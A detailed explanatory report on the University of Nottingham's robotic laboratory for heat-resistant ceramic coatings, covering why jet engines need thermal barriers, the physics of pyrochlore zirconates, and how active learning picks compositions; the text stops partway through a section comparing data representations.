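# The University of Nottingham's self-driving laboratory for heat-resistant coatings

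## What was built at Nottingham and what it is for

The University of Nottingham's self-driving laboratory is a robotic system that makes small ceramic samples. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. The Nottingham system is meant to help find better thermal barrier coatings, the thin ceramic layers that keep heat from the metal parts of a jet engine. Researchers at the university's Centre of Excellence in Coating and Surface Engineering announced it in late October 2026, and their article appeared in the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers who commented publicly were Tanvir Hussain, professor of coatings and surface engineering, and Mohammadreza Lalegani Dezaki, a research fellow in mechanical and manufacturing engineering.

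The university's release, which ran on 27 October as AZoRobotics' *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026), lists two robotic arms, a specially designed liquid-dispensing tool, laboratory equipment (a furnace among it) and purpose-built software. The team first calibrated the dispensing tool with different liquids and found it accurate. It then had the system run a sequence of four operations automatically:

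- prepare a precursor solution, meaning dissolved metal salts, mixed in the right proportions, that become the ceramic when heated
- transfer the material for furnace processing
- manage its controlled cooling
- retrieve the processed sample

Attwood (2026), in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*, reports the same sequence for the trade magazine Laboratory News. Attwood also reports Lalegani Dezaki's explanation that the aim was to combine operations people normally perform separately into one robotic workflow. Robots that repeat a single laboratory task are common, but Hussain says it is difficult to keep the process reliable from one stage to the next, especially where liquid handling is combined with high temperatures. A gripper that carries a vessel of liquid at room temperature must later handle the same material fresh from a furnace, which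 is presumably why cooling is a separate step.

The university separately says that its researchers "identified and prepared" several candidate ceramics with a crystal structure known as pyrochlore, using active learning, a kind of machine learning that chooses which new data to collect so that few experiments are needed. It does not say in the release that the robots prepared them. *Active Learning Driven Materials Discovery for Low Thermal Conductivity Rare-Earth Pyrochlore* (Chowdhury, Rincón Romero and colleagues, 2025) had already described similar work from the same centre, in which active learning proposed four compositions over two rounds and the researchers made them with ordinary bench equipment. The method described there includes no robot. It is unclear from the release whether the October candidates are those four or later ones. Either way, the announcement is evidence that the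 machines can carry a sample from liquid to fired product and that an algorithm has suggested ceramics that people could make, but not that the algorithm has yet directed the machines.

Hussain's comment, carried by AZoRobotics, fits this reading. Hussain claims to have dealt with "an important part" of the problem and describes linking the robots more closely to software that plans the experiments as an opportunity, so that closer link is still in the future. The release also gives no dispensing error, furnace temperature or sample count to support the words "accurate" and "reliable".

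The project behind the laboratory is about five years old. Hussain's staff page at the University of Nottingham lists a fellowship of £2,122,347 for 2021–26 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, under the title "Advanced ceramics from liquid feedstock for aerospace propulsion". The centre grew out of that grant. The University of Nottingham's *What do you know about the fellowship?*, the project's web page, describes a "material discovery apparatus" that dispenses and mixes different compositions, guided by a machine-learning model, and feeds the liquid directly to a plasma spray gun. An undated University of Nottingham job advertisement, which survives only as a repost, describes hardware including pumps, stepper motors and a robot arm to deliver material to the furnace or the spray gun. The advertised post was to work towards a closed loop,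 a cycle of choosing, making and measuring that runs without a person. It is unclear how much of the earlier apparatus went into the 2026 system, but the ambition predates that system, and the October demonstration achieves part of it.

### Why a jet engine needs a ceramic heat shield

A gas turbine turns more of its fuel into useful work when the gas entering it is hotter, but its metal parts limit how hot that gas can be. Besmann, in *Interface Science of Thermal Barrier Coatings*, writes that combustion environments exceed 1,600 °C, while the nickel-based superalloys in the most demanding parts of the engine melt at 1,230–1,315 °C. Even well below its melting point, hot metal slowly stretches under load and its surface oxidises. Chowdhury and colleagues put the working limit of these alloys at 850 °C.

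Engine makers deal with the gap by both blowing cooler air through passages inside the turbine blades and coating the outside with ceramic. A statement about Hussain's fellowship from UKARC, a consortium of British universities that do aerospace research, describes blades that turn 10,000 times a minute and reach 1,300 °C under a ceramic layer about a fifth of a millimetre thick. That layer accounts for a drop of 200–300 °C between the gas and the metal surface. In the University of Nottingham's *Artificial intelligence-driven ceramic coatings for greener aviation*, Hussain compares the blade to an ice cube that has to survive in an oven at 200 °C. The comparison leaves out the cooling air, without which no coating would help for long, because the ceramic only slows the flow of heat into the blade and the air has to carry that heat away.

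How large a drop a coating provides depends on its thermal conductivity, which is how readily a material carries heat, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK). For a steady flow of heat straight through a flat layer, the relation is

ΔT = q × d / k

where ΔT is the temperature difference across the layer, q the heat flowing through each square metre, d the thickness and k the thermal conductivity. Take a heat flow of one million watts per square metre, a plausible figure for a turbine, and a layer 0.2 mm thick. With a conductivity of 2.3 W/mK, roughly that of today's standard ceramic, the drop is about 87 °C. Halve the conductivity and the drop doubles to about 174 °C, with no added thickness or weight. (In a real engine the gain is somewhat smaller, since a better insulator also reduces the heat flow.) Pores help too, because the gas in them conducts poorly, and manufacturers leave pores in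 their coatings on purpose.

The same relation explains why published figures for the benefit disagree. *A Methodological Study on Data Representation for Machine Learning Modelling* (2025), an earlier paper from the Nottingham group, gives a temperature reduction of 100–200 °C, while the fellowship statement gives 200–300 °C. Thickness, porosity and heat flow vary from one engine part to another, so no single figure applies to every coating.

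Designers can use the extra margin to run the metal cooler, so the part lasts longer, or to run the gas hotter, so the engine burns less fuel. Hussain estimates that a one per cent gain in efficiency in a 300-megawatt engine saves 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and about $2 million of fuel a year. Engines of that size are used in power stations, but aircraft engines use these coatings too.

### Where the standard ceramic gives out

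Since the 1970s the standard material has been yttria-stabilised zirconia (YSZ), which is zirconium oxide with a little yttrium oxide added. *Synthesis and Characterization of Compositionally Complex (Gd/Ho/Er/Dy)2Zr2O7 Thin Film Combinatorial Library* (2026), a study of possible successors, still describes YSZ as the commercial standard. It credits YSZ with a thermal conductivity of about 2.3 W/mK that stays low over a wide range of temperatures, a high tolerance of sudden heating and cooling, and resistance to oxidation.

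YSZ's weakness is its crystal structure. As pure zirconia cools, it changes from a tetragonal to a monoclinic structure and swells by about 3–5 per cent, which cracks a thin, brittle layer. According to *A Review on the Evolution of Thermal and Environmental Barrier Coating Systems*, adding 7–8 per cent yttria by weight prevents this change by holding the ceramic in a metastable tetragonal form. Metastable means that the atoms would settle into a different arrangement if they could move freely, but below 1,200 °C they move too slowly for that to matter, even in long service. Above about 1,200 °C, the yttria begins to redistribute, and the ceramic separates into a cubic phase and an ordinary tetragonal phase (a phase is a region of a solid with one crystal structure). The tetragonal phase now has too little yttria, so it can become monoclinic and swell the next time the engine cools.

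An engine can briefly exceed 1,200 °C because the special form loses stability gradually. The 2026 thin-film study found that it becomes steadily less stable above roughly 1,200–1,300 °C, and *Critical Raw Materials Saving by Protective Coatings under Extreme Conditions* reports that the transformation generally follows more than 100 hours of exposure. An airline that wants thousands of hours from a part therefore cannot plan to run it above the limit.

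Meanwhile, heat damages YSZ in other ways. The ceramic sinters, meaning its grains fuse and its pores close, and its thermal conductivity can rise, so the coating insulates less well over time. Engines also take in sand, dust and volcanic ash, especially during take-off and landing. Engineers call this debris CMAS, after its main ingredients, the oxides of calcium, magnesium, aluminium and silicon. It can melt in the turbine, soak into the pores and strip away nearly the whole top layer. All of these problems get worse as engines run hotter.

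A successor to YSZ therefore needs more than low thermal conductivity. The Nottingham group's paper *A Methodological Study on Data Representation for Machine Learning Modelling* also lists resistance to cracking comparable to that of YSZ, a suitable rate of expansion on heating, a comparable life under repeated heating and cooling, better resistance to CMAS, and a crystal structure that remains stable at 1,200–1,300 °C. Expansion matters because a ceramic layer that expands much less than the metal beneath it will come off. Chowdhury and colleagues had their active-learning system search only for low conductivity because they considered it the most basic requirement. That is a reasonable place to start, but a sample with low conductivity must still meet the other requirements.

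### Why the search by hand is slow

The leading candidates combine zirconium with rare-earth elements, a family of chemically similar metals. A chemist can mix several rare earths in one ceramic to tune it or to replace a scarce element with a more available one, but the number of possible recipes grows very quickly. An earlier machine-learning study that Chowdhury and colleagues describe generated 6,188 ceramics containing five rare earths in equal shares. Varying the shares in steps of 5 per cent gives 3,876 recipes for each set of five elements, or about 24 million in total.

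But making even one composition takes considerable effort. In the 2025 Nottingham procedure, the researchers mixed metal salts with water and citric acid and heated the mixture at 1,000 °C for two hours. They ground the product in a ball mill for an hour, pressed the powder into pellets, and fired the pellets at 1,600 °C for six hours. The furnaces had to warm and cool slowly. At the stated rates, starting from room temperature, the first heating takes a little over five hours and the second about sixteen and a half, so the material spends about 22 hours in furnaces before anyone measures it. The researchers made two pellets of each composition in case one had defects, and then had to identify the crystal structure, find the density and measure how quickly heat passed through the pellet.

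Automation can remove the need for a person to be present at each handover, including those that happen overnight. Robots cannot make a furnace cycle much shorter, but the Nottingham group had already eased that constraint by choosing a firing schedule that suited several compositions at once.

Computer simulation is an alternative to bench work, but detailed simulations need a great deal of computing and have theoretical limits. Existing measurements are also hard to use. Chowdhury and colleagues complain that published conductivities for even the simple, single-element rare-earth oxides are inconsistent, as are the procedures behind them, which makes it hard to pool results from different laboratories and train a model on them. The Nottingham researchers told Attwood that they expect the platform to support more reproducible work as well as more of it. Reproducibility may turn out to be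 the better argument for robots, because a machine that prepares every sample in the same way would produce the consistent data that the field lacks.

### What makes a laboratory self-driving

The term "self-driving laboratory" comes from self-driving cars. In *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery*, an article from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, Squires (2026) writes that artificial intelligence takes a car from one point to another without a human driver, and that researchers there are applying a similar idea to linked laboratory tasks.

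Software chooses a ceramic composition, machines make it, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurements to update its predictions before choosing again. If any of these four steps is not automated, a person has to do it or the cycle stops.

Other laboratories have linked more of these steps than the Nottingham release reports. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a system that makes thin metal films and decides on the next step "without waiting for a human". In *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat*, Gaulin reports on University of Toronto work that is closer to jet engines. A closed-loop system there combined active learning, automated metal printing and testing, and identified six printable alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium, some of which kept their hardness or resisted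 oxidation at high temperature better than established materials.

The October demonstration at Nottingham automated part of the second step, making, from liquid ingredients to a fired and cooled sample. The announced sequence does not include grinding and pressing, which the 2025 procedure needed before a pellet could be tested, or any measurement of the product. For the choosing and learning steps, the group has software that it has used with samples made by hand. By a strict definition, then, the team is still working towards a self-driving laboratory and has so far shown automation of part of the process.

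The next three sections cover choosing, including the appeal of pyrochlore ceramics, how active learning picks among them, and the results of its picks so far. The report then turns to making, from dispensing the liquids to heating in the furnace, and then to measuring. Learning depends on getting the measurements back to the software, so the report discusses it together with how much of the loop runs without people. Spraying a finished ceramic onto an engine part is outside these four steps and is covered last, before the evidence as a whole.

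## Why pyrochlore ceramics are candidates for heat shields

The Nottingham group searches among rare-earth zirconates, which are ceramics of zirconium, oxygen and one or more rare earths. Many of them have the pyrochlore structure. They generally conduct less heat than YSZ, and they keep their structure at temperatures where YSZ separates into two phases. Their main weaknesses are low thermal expansion and low toughness. Chemists hope to improve both by mixing several rare earths in one ceramic.

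### How heat crosses an insulating crystal

In a metal, free electrons carry most of the heat. Zirconates have almost none, so heat travels through them as vibrations of the atoms. Bonds tie each atom to its neighbours, and an atom that shakes hard at the hot side sets the next ones moving, so waves run through the crystal. Physicists treat these waves as packets called phonons, which behave rather like the particles of a gas. According to Clarke, Oechsner and Padture (2012), in *Thermal-barrier coatings for more efficient gas-turbine engines*, phonons carry the bulk of the heat in these oxides, and the scattering of phonons determines how well the oxide resists it. (A coating also has to reflect much of the radiant heat from the gas, which is a separate problem.)

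The comparison with a gas gives a simple formula:

k = (1/3) × C × v × l

Here k is the thermal conductivity, C the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of the solid by one kelvin, v the average speed of the phonons, and l their mean free path, the average distance a phonon travels before something scatters it. The factor of one third arises because phonons move in all three dimensions and heat flows along only one. For a zirconate, C is roughly 2.4 million joules per cubic metre per kelvin and v is roughly 4,000 metres per second. A conductivity of 2 W/mK then implies a mean free path of about 0.6 nanometres, only two or three times the distance between neighbouring atoms.

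The heat capacity, C, varies little among ceramics of this kind at high temperature, so a designer has to work on the wave speed, v, and the path length, l. In *Oxide Materials with Low Thermal Conductivity*, Winter and Clarke (2007) began with the electrically insulating crystals that conduct heat best, such as diamond and beryllium oxide, which have light atoms, stiff bonds, high purity and few defects. They then looked for materials with the opposite traits: heavy atoms and weak bonds, which slow the waves, and a lot of disorder, which shortens their path.

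Even a flawless crystal has some resistance to heat flow, because phonons scatter one another, and this scattering increases as the crystal's vibrations grow with temperature. *Thermal Conductivity of UO2 with Defects via DFT+U Calculation* reports that the calculated conductivity of defect-free uranium dioxide falls from 11.8 W/mK at 27 °C to 1.97 W/mK at about 1,530 °C.

Irregularities in the crystal add to this. An atom much heavier than its neighbours responds more slowly to a passing wave, an atom of the wrong size strains the bonds around it, and a missing oxygen atom removes both a mass and its bonds. YSZ relies mainly on these oxygen vacancies. Yttrium carries a charge of 3+ where zirconium carries 4+, so the crystal lacks one oxygen atom for every two yttrium atoms. Winter and Clarke put the spacing between vacancies at about 1.25 nanometres in typical YSZ. Adding more yttria eventually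 stops helping, which researchers attribute to the vacancies and yttrium atoms settling into an ordered pattern. Yttrium also adds little variation in mass, because it has nearly the same mass as zirconium. Hafnium is about the same size as zirconium but almost twice as heavy. When Winter and Clarke replaced some of the zirconium with hafnium, the conductivity fell further, most of all when the two were present in nearly equal amounts.

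There is a limit to this, because a phonon's path cannot usefully be shorter than the distance between atoms. One of the estimates that Winter and Clarke used is

k_min = 0.87 × k_B × Ω^(−2/3) × (E/ρ)^(1/2)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, Ω the average volume per atom, E the stiffness (Young's modulus) and ρ the density. For lanthanum zirconate, with a stiffness of about 240 gigapascals and a density of 6 grams per cubic centimetre, it comes to about 1.3 W/mK. If that is right, a dense zirconate can cut the 2.3 W/mK of YSZ by a little over two-fifths at most. The estimate is rough, however. Close to the limit the idea of a travelling wave breaks down, and *Short range order and origin of the low thermal conductivity* attributes the glass-like conduction of some complex oxides to "diffusons", vibrations that spread without travelling as waves.

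### Pyrochlore, fluorite and the size rule

Pyrochlore is a variation on a simpler structure, fluorite, which has two oxygen sites for every metal atom. In the formula A2B2O7, A is a rare earth with a charge of 3+ and B is zirconium with a charge of 4+. The four metal atoms carry a total charge of 14+, and seven oxygen ions at 2− balance it. Fluorite has eight oxygen sites for every four metal atoms, so in pyrochlore one site in eight is empty.

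In pyrochlore, the A atoms, B atoms and empty sites are arranged in a fixed pattern. The disordered version, called defect fluorite, has the same composition, but its A and B atoms share one set of positions at random, and its empty sites are also randomly placed. The pyrochlore pattern repeats over twice the distance in each direction that defect fluorite's does, which makes a repeating unit of 88 atoms. Ordered empty sites do not scatter phonons the way random ones do, so pyrochlore's low thermal conductivity comes more from its heavy atoms and its large, complicated repeating unit.

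Which structure forms depends mainly on size. In pyrochlore, each rare-earth atom has eight oxygen neighbours and each zirconium atom has six. If the two metals differ enough in size, sorting them into separate positions relieves strain. If they are close in size there is little to gain, and the disordered arrangement wins. Song and Luo (2026), in *Ultrahigh-Entropy Compositionally Complex Ceramics*, give the usual threshold for zirconates with one rare earth as a radius ratio R_A/R_B of about 1.46, with fluorite below it and pyrochlore above. With radii in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), three rare earths work out as follows:

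- lanthanum: 1.16 / 0.72 = 1.61, well inside the pyrochlore range
- gadolinium: 1.053 / 0.72 = 1.46, on the boundary
- ytterbium: 0.985 / 0.72 = 1.37, fluorite

The figure of 0.72 is zirconium's radius with six oxygen neighbours. Winter and Clarke list its radius with eight, 0.84, which would put all three in the fluorite range.

Gadolinium's ratio is 1.4625, just above the minimum for pyrochlore. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore used a high firing temperature and slow heating and cooling to make sure that gadolinium zirconate formed pyrochlore. They say that every rare earth after gadolinium in the series forms fluorite. *Synthesis and Characterization of Compositionally Complex (Gd/Ho/Er/Dy)2Zr2O7 Thin Film Combinatorial Library* places the boundary two elements later, after dysprosium, whose ratio is only about 1.43, and adds that processing can change the structure near the boundary.

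The rule is less reliable for mixtures, for which researchers use the average radius of the A atoms. Song and Luo describe earlier work in which both phases appeared together at average ratios between 1.40 and 1.50 when the atoms differed strongly in size. In their own ceramics, which contain 16 to 19 metals, pyrochlore formed at ratios down to about 1.40 and two-phase mixtures were rarer. The thin-film study cites an exception above the threshold, an equal mixture of lanthanum, neodymium, samarium, gadolinium and ytterbium that formed fluorite although its average ratio is about 1.50. The Nottingham group faced the same uncertainty when its second round of compositions formed two phases.

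A heat shield can work well without the pyrochlore structure. *A Review on the Evolution of Thermal and Environmental Barrier Coating Systems* describes experiments in which ytterbium turned gadolinium zirconate from pyrochlore into fluorite. Its thermal conductivity fell and its thermal expansion rose, which are both improvements for a heat shield. The structure matters more to the laboratory's search, because a model trained on pyrochlores may predict badly for fluorites, and measuring a sample that contains both phases gives one value for two materials.

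### What mixing rare earths does

Rare earths can replace one another in the crystal, but they differ in size and mass. From lanthanum to ytterbium, the atomic mass rises by about a quarter and the radius shrinks by 15 per cent. A mixture therefore puts unequal atoms in equivalent positions, which scatters phonons. Wang, Lan and Song (2023) concluded that such disorder accounts for most of the thermal resistance in high-entropy ceramics, and that collisions between phonons contribute less. Their calculations were for oxides with the rock-salt structure, but the same mechanism should operate in zirconates.

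"High-entropy" refers to the number of ways of arranging the atoms. For atoms sharing one set of positions, the ideal mixing entropy per atom is

S = −k_B × Σ x_i ln x_i

where x_i is the share of each element. Song and Luo give the common definition of a high-entropy ceramic as one with S above 1.5 k_B on at least one set of metal positions. Five elements in equal shares give 1.61 k_B and qualify, while four equal shares give 1.39 and do not. Five elements in shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 1.42, so they fall short as well. Nothing physical happens at 1.5, and many researchers now use the broader term "compositionally complex ceramics", which takes in unequal mixtures.

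The broader term came partly from an experiment. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Size Disorder as a Descriptor for Predicting Reduced Thermal Conductivity*, made and measured 22 pyrochlores, 18 of them mixtures of medium or high entropy. They fired the pellets at 1,600 °C for 24 hours and corrected the results for pores. The mixtures conducted up to 35 per cent less heat than the simple pyrochlores. The team then looked for the quantity that best tracked the conductivity, and the winner was size disorder:

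δ = √( Σ x_i (1 − r_i / r̄)² )

where r_i is the radius of each element and r̄ the average. They calculated it separately for the A and B positions and combined the two as √(δ_A² + δ_B²). Take their ceramic with three parts samarium to one part ytterbium at A, and equal parts titanium and zirconium at B. The A positions contribute 3.9 per cent and the B positions 8.7 per cent, for a total of 9.5 per cent, and the measured conductivity was 1.40 W/mK.

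Size disorder accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in conductivity across all the samples, more than entropy or mass did. The three high-entropy samples had conductivities of about 2 W/mK, while the lowest value in the study, 1.36 W/mK, came from a medium-entropy mixture that included titanium. Titanium is small and light, and Wright and colleagues suggest that it also rattles in its position, which would scatter phonons further. The Nottingham group allowed only zirconium at the B positions to keep synthesis simple. This rules out mixing elements there, which was the larger source of size disorder in Wright's samples.

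Size disorder does not always predict which composition has the lowest thermal conductivity. The thin-film study used four metal targets to deposit a film whose proportions of gadolinium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium changed gradually across a disc. Conductivity was lowest in a region rich in dysprosium and gadolinium, away from both the equal mixture and the point of greatest predicted size disorder. The film was fluorite throughout, so the result does not contradict Wright's work on pyrochlores, but it suggests that the rule may not apply to fluorites. *A Step Forward from High-Entropy Ceramics to Compositionally Complex Ceramics* (2020) had already described it as unlikely that any single quantity could predict conductivity in all such ceramics.

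Very low published thermal conductivities may also be unreliable. Wright and colleagues remade a five-element zirconate for which another group had reported 0.76 W/mK at room temperature, and they measured 2.06 W/mK. They suspected that an unknown feature of the original sample's microstructure caused the difference. The earlier figure is also well below the rough lower limit of 1.3 W/mK, but the thin-film study still quoted it as background in 2026.

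### How many recipes there are

If equal mixtures were always best, a chemist would only have to choose the elements. Since they are not, the shares matter too, which is how a single set of five rare earths yields the 3,876 recipes mentioned earlier. To count them, picture 20 tokens in a row, each worth 5 per cent. Four dividers placed in the 19 gaps between tokens split the row into five shares, and the number of ways to place them is

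(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,876

The Nottingham procedure keeps each recipe in the furnace for 22 hours, so one furnace firing one recipe at a time would take almost ten years to fire every recipe. Steps of 1 per cent would raise the number of recipes to about 3.8 million.

Neighbouring recipes usually behave alike, so nobody would need to make every one. But testing only widely spaced recipes can miss a narrow optimum or a sudden change of structure. In one of Song and Luo's 19-metal series, a mixing variable ran from 0 to 1, and the pyrochlore order disappeared abruptly between about 0.41 and 0.44.

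Simulating every recipe would also be impractical. *A Methodological Study on Data Representation for Machine Learning Modelling* cites work on half-Heuslers, a different family of compounds, where a detailed conductivity calculation took up to 72 hours per compound. At 72 hours each, 3,876 recipes would take 32 years to calculate one after another, and mixed pyrochlores would probably take longer because their repeating units are much larger. Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of inorganic materials*, consider exhaustive screening intractable even with today's faster methods, partly because real materials contain defects and several phases.

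The thin-film method is probably the best experimental reply, since one disc holds a continuous range of recipes. But a film 1.3 micrometres thick, deposited at room temperature, may not have the same structure as a fired pellet or a sprayed coating.

### What else a coating must withstand

The ceramic has to stay attached to metal through a metallic bond coat and a thin layer of aluminium oxide, which grows in service as the bond coat oxidises. According to the 2026 review, YSZ has an expansion of 10.5–11.5 millionths per kelvin, a good match for nickel alloys, while the low expansion of gadolinium and lanthanum zirconates leads to severe mismatch. Each extra millionth per kelvin of mismatch produces a strain of 0.1 per cent over a temperature change of 1,000 °C. In a dense zirconate with a stiffness of 240 gigapascals, that strain produces a stress of roughly 240 megapascals.

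Pores and fine cracks make a real coating much less stiff, which lowers the stress. The review treats low stiffness as desirable for this reason, but Wright and colleagues count it as an attraction for thermal barriers that their mixtures stayed stiff. Stiffness may help a coating resist wear, but it is hard to see how it helps where the ceramic and the metal expand by different amounts.

Toughness, written K_IC, measures how well a material stops a crack from growing. A crack of depth a under a stress σ starts to spread when σ√(πa) reaches K_IC. At 240 megapascals, a ceramic with a toughness of 1.8 MPa·m^½ can tolerate a crack about 18 micrometres deep, and one with a toughness of 1.0 only about 5 micrometres. YSZ resists cracking in an unusual way. Its crystal is slightly longer in one direction than in the others, and under stress small regions can switch which direction that is, absorbing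 energy that would otherwise drive the crack. Clarke, Oechsner and Padture note that this still works at engine temperatures. Pyrochlore and fluorite zirconates are cubic, so they have no long direction to switch and must get their toughness another way.

Zirconates remain stable at higher temperatures than YSZ, which begins to fail at 1,200 °C. *A data-driven comparative study of thermomechanical properties* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that they change from pyrochlore to fluorite at between 1,530 and 2,400 °C, depending on the rare earth. Oxygen also moves through pyrochlores more slowly than through YSZ, which should help protect the metal from oxidation. Gadolinium zirconate resists sintering better than YSZ above 1,300 °C, according to the 2026 review.

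Another strength of pyrochlore ceramics is their resistance to CMAS, the molten sand and ash described earlier. CMAS dissolves the yttria out of YSZ, which then swells on cooling, as it does after overheating. Some zirconates react with the melt quickly enough to seal themselves. The review describes a gadolinium zirconate coating with 10 per cent ytterbium that formed a dense layer within an hour. This layer blocked the melt and had hardly thickened after 100 hours.

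Reactivity is a drawback on the metal side of the coating, where these zirconates tend to react with the aluminium oxide to form new compounds. The usual remedy is a layer of YSZ between the zirconate and the metal, which also eases the mismatch in thermal expansion.

### Where insulation and toughness conflict

The lowest published conductivities for zirconates are well below the value for YSZ, but the highest overlap with it. The table also includes rare-earth tantalates, a rival family, for comparison.

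| Ceramic | Conductivity (W/mK) | Basis | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zirconates with one rare earth | 1.7–2.8 | Computed for 27 °C, with 5% pores | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lanthanum zirconate | 1.6 | Measured at 1,000 °C | The 2026 thin-film study, from earlier work |
| Equal La, Nd, Sm, Gd and Yb zirconate | 0.9–1.72 | Measured from 0 to 1,000 °C | The 2026 thin-film study, from earlier work |
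| Sm, Eu, Gd and Yb with Ti, Hf and Zr | 1.36 | Measured at room temperature, corrected for pores | Wright and colleagues |
| Tantalates with one rare earth | 0.76–1.52 | Computed for 27 °C, with 5% pores | Zhang and colleagues |

The computed range for zirconates treats every rare earth as if it formed pyrochlore, including the small ones that form fluorite in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated that the zirconates are tougher, at about 1.8 MPa·m^½ compared with about 1.6 for the tantalates. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the regular, symmetrical zirconate structure resists cracks better, while the distorted tantalate structure blocks heat better. The 2026 review describes a similar unsolved problem in zirconia with several rare earths added, where distorting the lattice lowers the thermal conductivity and hardens the ceramic but also makes it more brittle.

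The evidence for a strict trade-off is weaker than the calculation suggests. In measurements, tantalates are often at least as tough as zirconates, with values from 1.0 to 2.6 MPa·m^½. Zhang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to grain boundaries, pores and leftover stresses, which their model of a perfect crystal leaves out. They also found that tantalates with more irregular bonds tended to be tougher. A computed toughness of 1.8 MPa·m^½ is also a poor guide to how a zirconate coating will behave. It falls within the 1–2 MPa·m^½ range that the Nottingham group, in its methodological paper, treats as comparable to YSZ, but in the same paper the group judges ordinary pyrochlores much less tough than YSZ and unsuitable as replacements for it.

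A search for low thermal conductivity alone could lead towards brittle ceramics, though it is uncertain how strongly. The layer of YSZ under the zirconate reduces the risk from brittleness because YSZ is tougher and sits next to the metal, where much of the stress from mismatched expansion arises. But the zirconate on top still has to survive thermal shock and impacts from particles in the gas.

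## How active learning chooses the next composition

The university says in its October 2026 release, carried by AZoRobotics, that active learning guides the laboratory. It does not say whether this is the same search the group had already described in a November 2025 preprint (Chowdhury et al.).

Active learning on its own is used to build a model that is accurate across the whole range of compositions. In one alloy study that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, a model trained on 27 per cent of the 2,198 alloys reached 95 per cent accuracy, about as good as an ordinary model trained on 80 per cent. The Nottingham group mainly wanted a ceramic with low thermal conductivity, so it used Bayesian optimisation, a version of active learning that chooses experiments to reach a particular goal. The centre had already tried this on plasma spraying of silicon, where adding six data points to the original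 26 spray runs cut the model's error by about half.

The procedure for the ceramics runs as follows:

1. Collect measured conductivities and describe each ceramic by five numbers, its descriptors.
2. Train a surrogate model, a quick statistical model that predicts the conductivity and its own uncertainty.
3. Set upper and lower limits for each descriptor.
4. Score points within those limits with an acquisition function, which combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number.
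5. Keep the point with the highest score as the target.
6. Generate real compositions and pick the two whose descriptors are closest to the target.
7. Make and measure them, add the results to the data, and start again.

Every step before anyone mixes a solution takes place on a computer, so the optimiser can evaluate any number of compositions first.

### The measurements behind the model

The training data come from a single laboratory, the San Diego group of Wright and colleagues, whose 22 pyrochlores appeared earlier. Using one source avoids inconsistencies between laboratories but makes the dataset very small. Chowdhury and colleagues give its size as both 23 and 21 compositions. To move the search towards lower conductivities, they dropped one ceramic, a titanate at 2.88 W/mK, which leaves 21. The 23 may include the two compositions added in the first round.

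Half of the training values lie below 1.97 W/mK and three-quarters below 2.145, with few between 1.8 and 2.0. All of them are room-temperature values, so they give the model no information about how a ceramic conducts heat in a hot engine. The San Diego group also started from dry oxide powders instead of dissolved salts, and fired its pellets four times as long as the Nottingham group. Both groups measured conductivity by the laser-flash method, which makes their results easier to compare.

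A more serious mismatch is that almost all the training ceramics have several elements at both the A and B positions, while the search allows only zirconium at B. The model therefore has to make predictions for a family of ceramics with only a few examples in the training data. The search could never propose the ceramic with the lowest thermal conductivity in the data, 1.36 W/mK, because that ceramic contains titanium.

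### Five numbers for each ceramic

The descriptors are the mean radius and mean mass of the atoms at each of A and B, and the configurational entropy, which measures how mixed the composition is. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the radii and masses because an earlier computational study had found that they strongly affect the thermal properties of pyrochlores.

The means are simple weighted averages. In a zirconate with equal parts lanthanum and ytterbium at A, the mean radius is (1.16 + 0.985) / 2 = 1.07 ångströms and the mean mass is (138.9 + 173.0) / 2 = 156 atomic mass units. The entropy is a little more complicated, because it covers every set of positions in the crystal:

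EM = L × (−Σ_S Σ_i a_S X_i ln X_i) / Σ_S a_S

Here a_S is the number of sites in set S, X_i is the share of those sites that element i fills, and L is the number of sets. For pyrochlore, the group takes L as 5, counting the oxygen vacancy, and the sites add up to 11. When zirconium alone fills the B sites, only the two A sites contribute, and the formula reduces to 0.91 × (−Σ x ln x), where x is the share of each rare earth. Five rare earths in equal shares give 1.46.

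For the search, the group set these limits:

| Descriptor | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean radius at A (ångströms) | 0.985 (ytterbium) | 1.16 (lanthanum) |
| Mean radius at B (ångströms) | 0.72 (zirconium) | 0.72 (zirconium) |
| Mean mass at A (atomic mass units) | 138.9 (lanthanum) | 173.0 (ytterbium) |
| Mean mass at B (atomic mass units) | 91.2 (zirconium) | 91.2 (zirconium) |
| Entropy | 0 | 3 |

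Only three of the five inputs can vary, and the model's predictions depended more on the other two. Chowdhury and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs that produced it, and found that the mean radius and mass at B mattered most and the mean radius at A mattered least. A model can make good predictions for the San Diego ceramics by separating those that contain titanium from those that don't, but that distinction doesn't help in choosing among zirconates.

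The descriptors also leave out size disorder, the quantity that Wright and colleagues found to track conductivity best. The lanthanum–ytterbium zirconate above and one with equal parts europium and gadolinium both have a mean radius of about 1.07 ångströms, a mean mass of about 155 and the same entropy, so the model can hardly distinguish them. But their size disorders are 8.2 and 0.6 per cent. In a later test on the group's own samples, one of the model's largest errors was for a lanthanum–ytterbium zirconate, with a predicted conductivity of 1.92 W/mK and a measured value of 1.51. One sample is weak evidence, but a conductivity below the prediction is what one would expect from high size disorder.

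### What the September 2025 comparison found

Two months before the preprint, the group compared three ways of representing the same ceramics as data for machine learning. *A Methodological Study on Data Representation for Machine Learning Modelling* tested them on 21 of the San Diego compositions.

The compositional representation lists the share of each element at A and at B. The crystallographic representation uses averages of properties such as radius and mass, along with entropy, the size of the repeating unit and a few others. The third is a crystal graph, in which each atom in the repeating unit is a node and bonds link it to neighbours within 3 ångströms. A neural network passes information along these links so that each atom's description includes its surroundings, then combines the descriptions of all the atoms into a single prediction.

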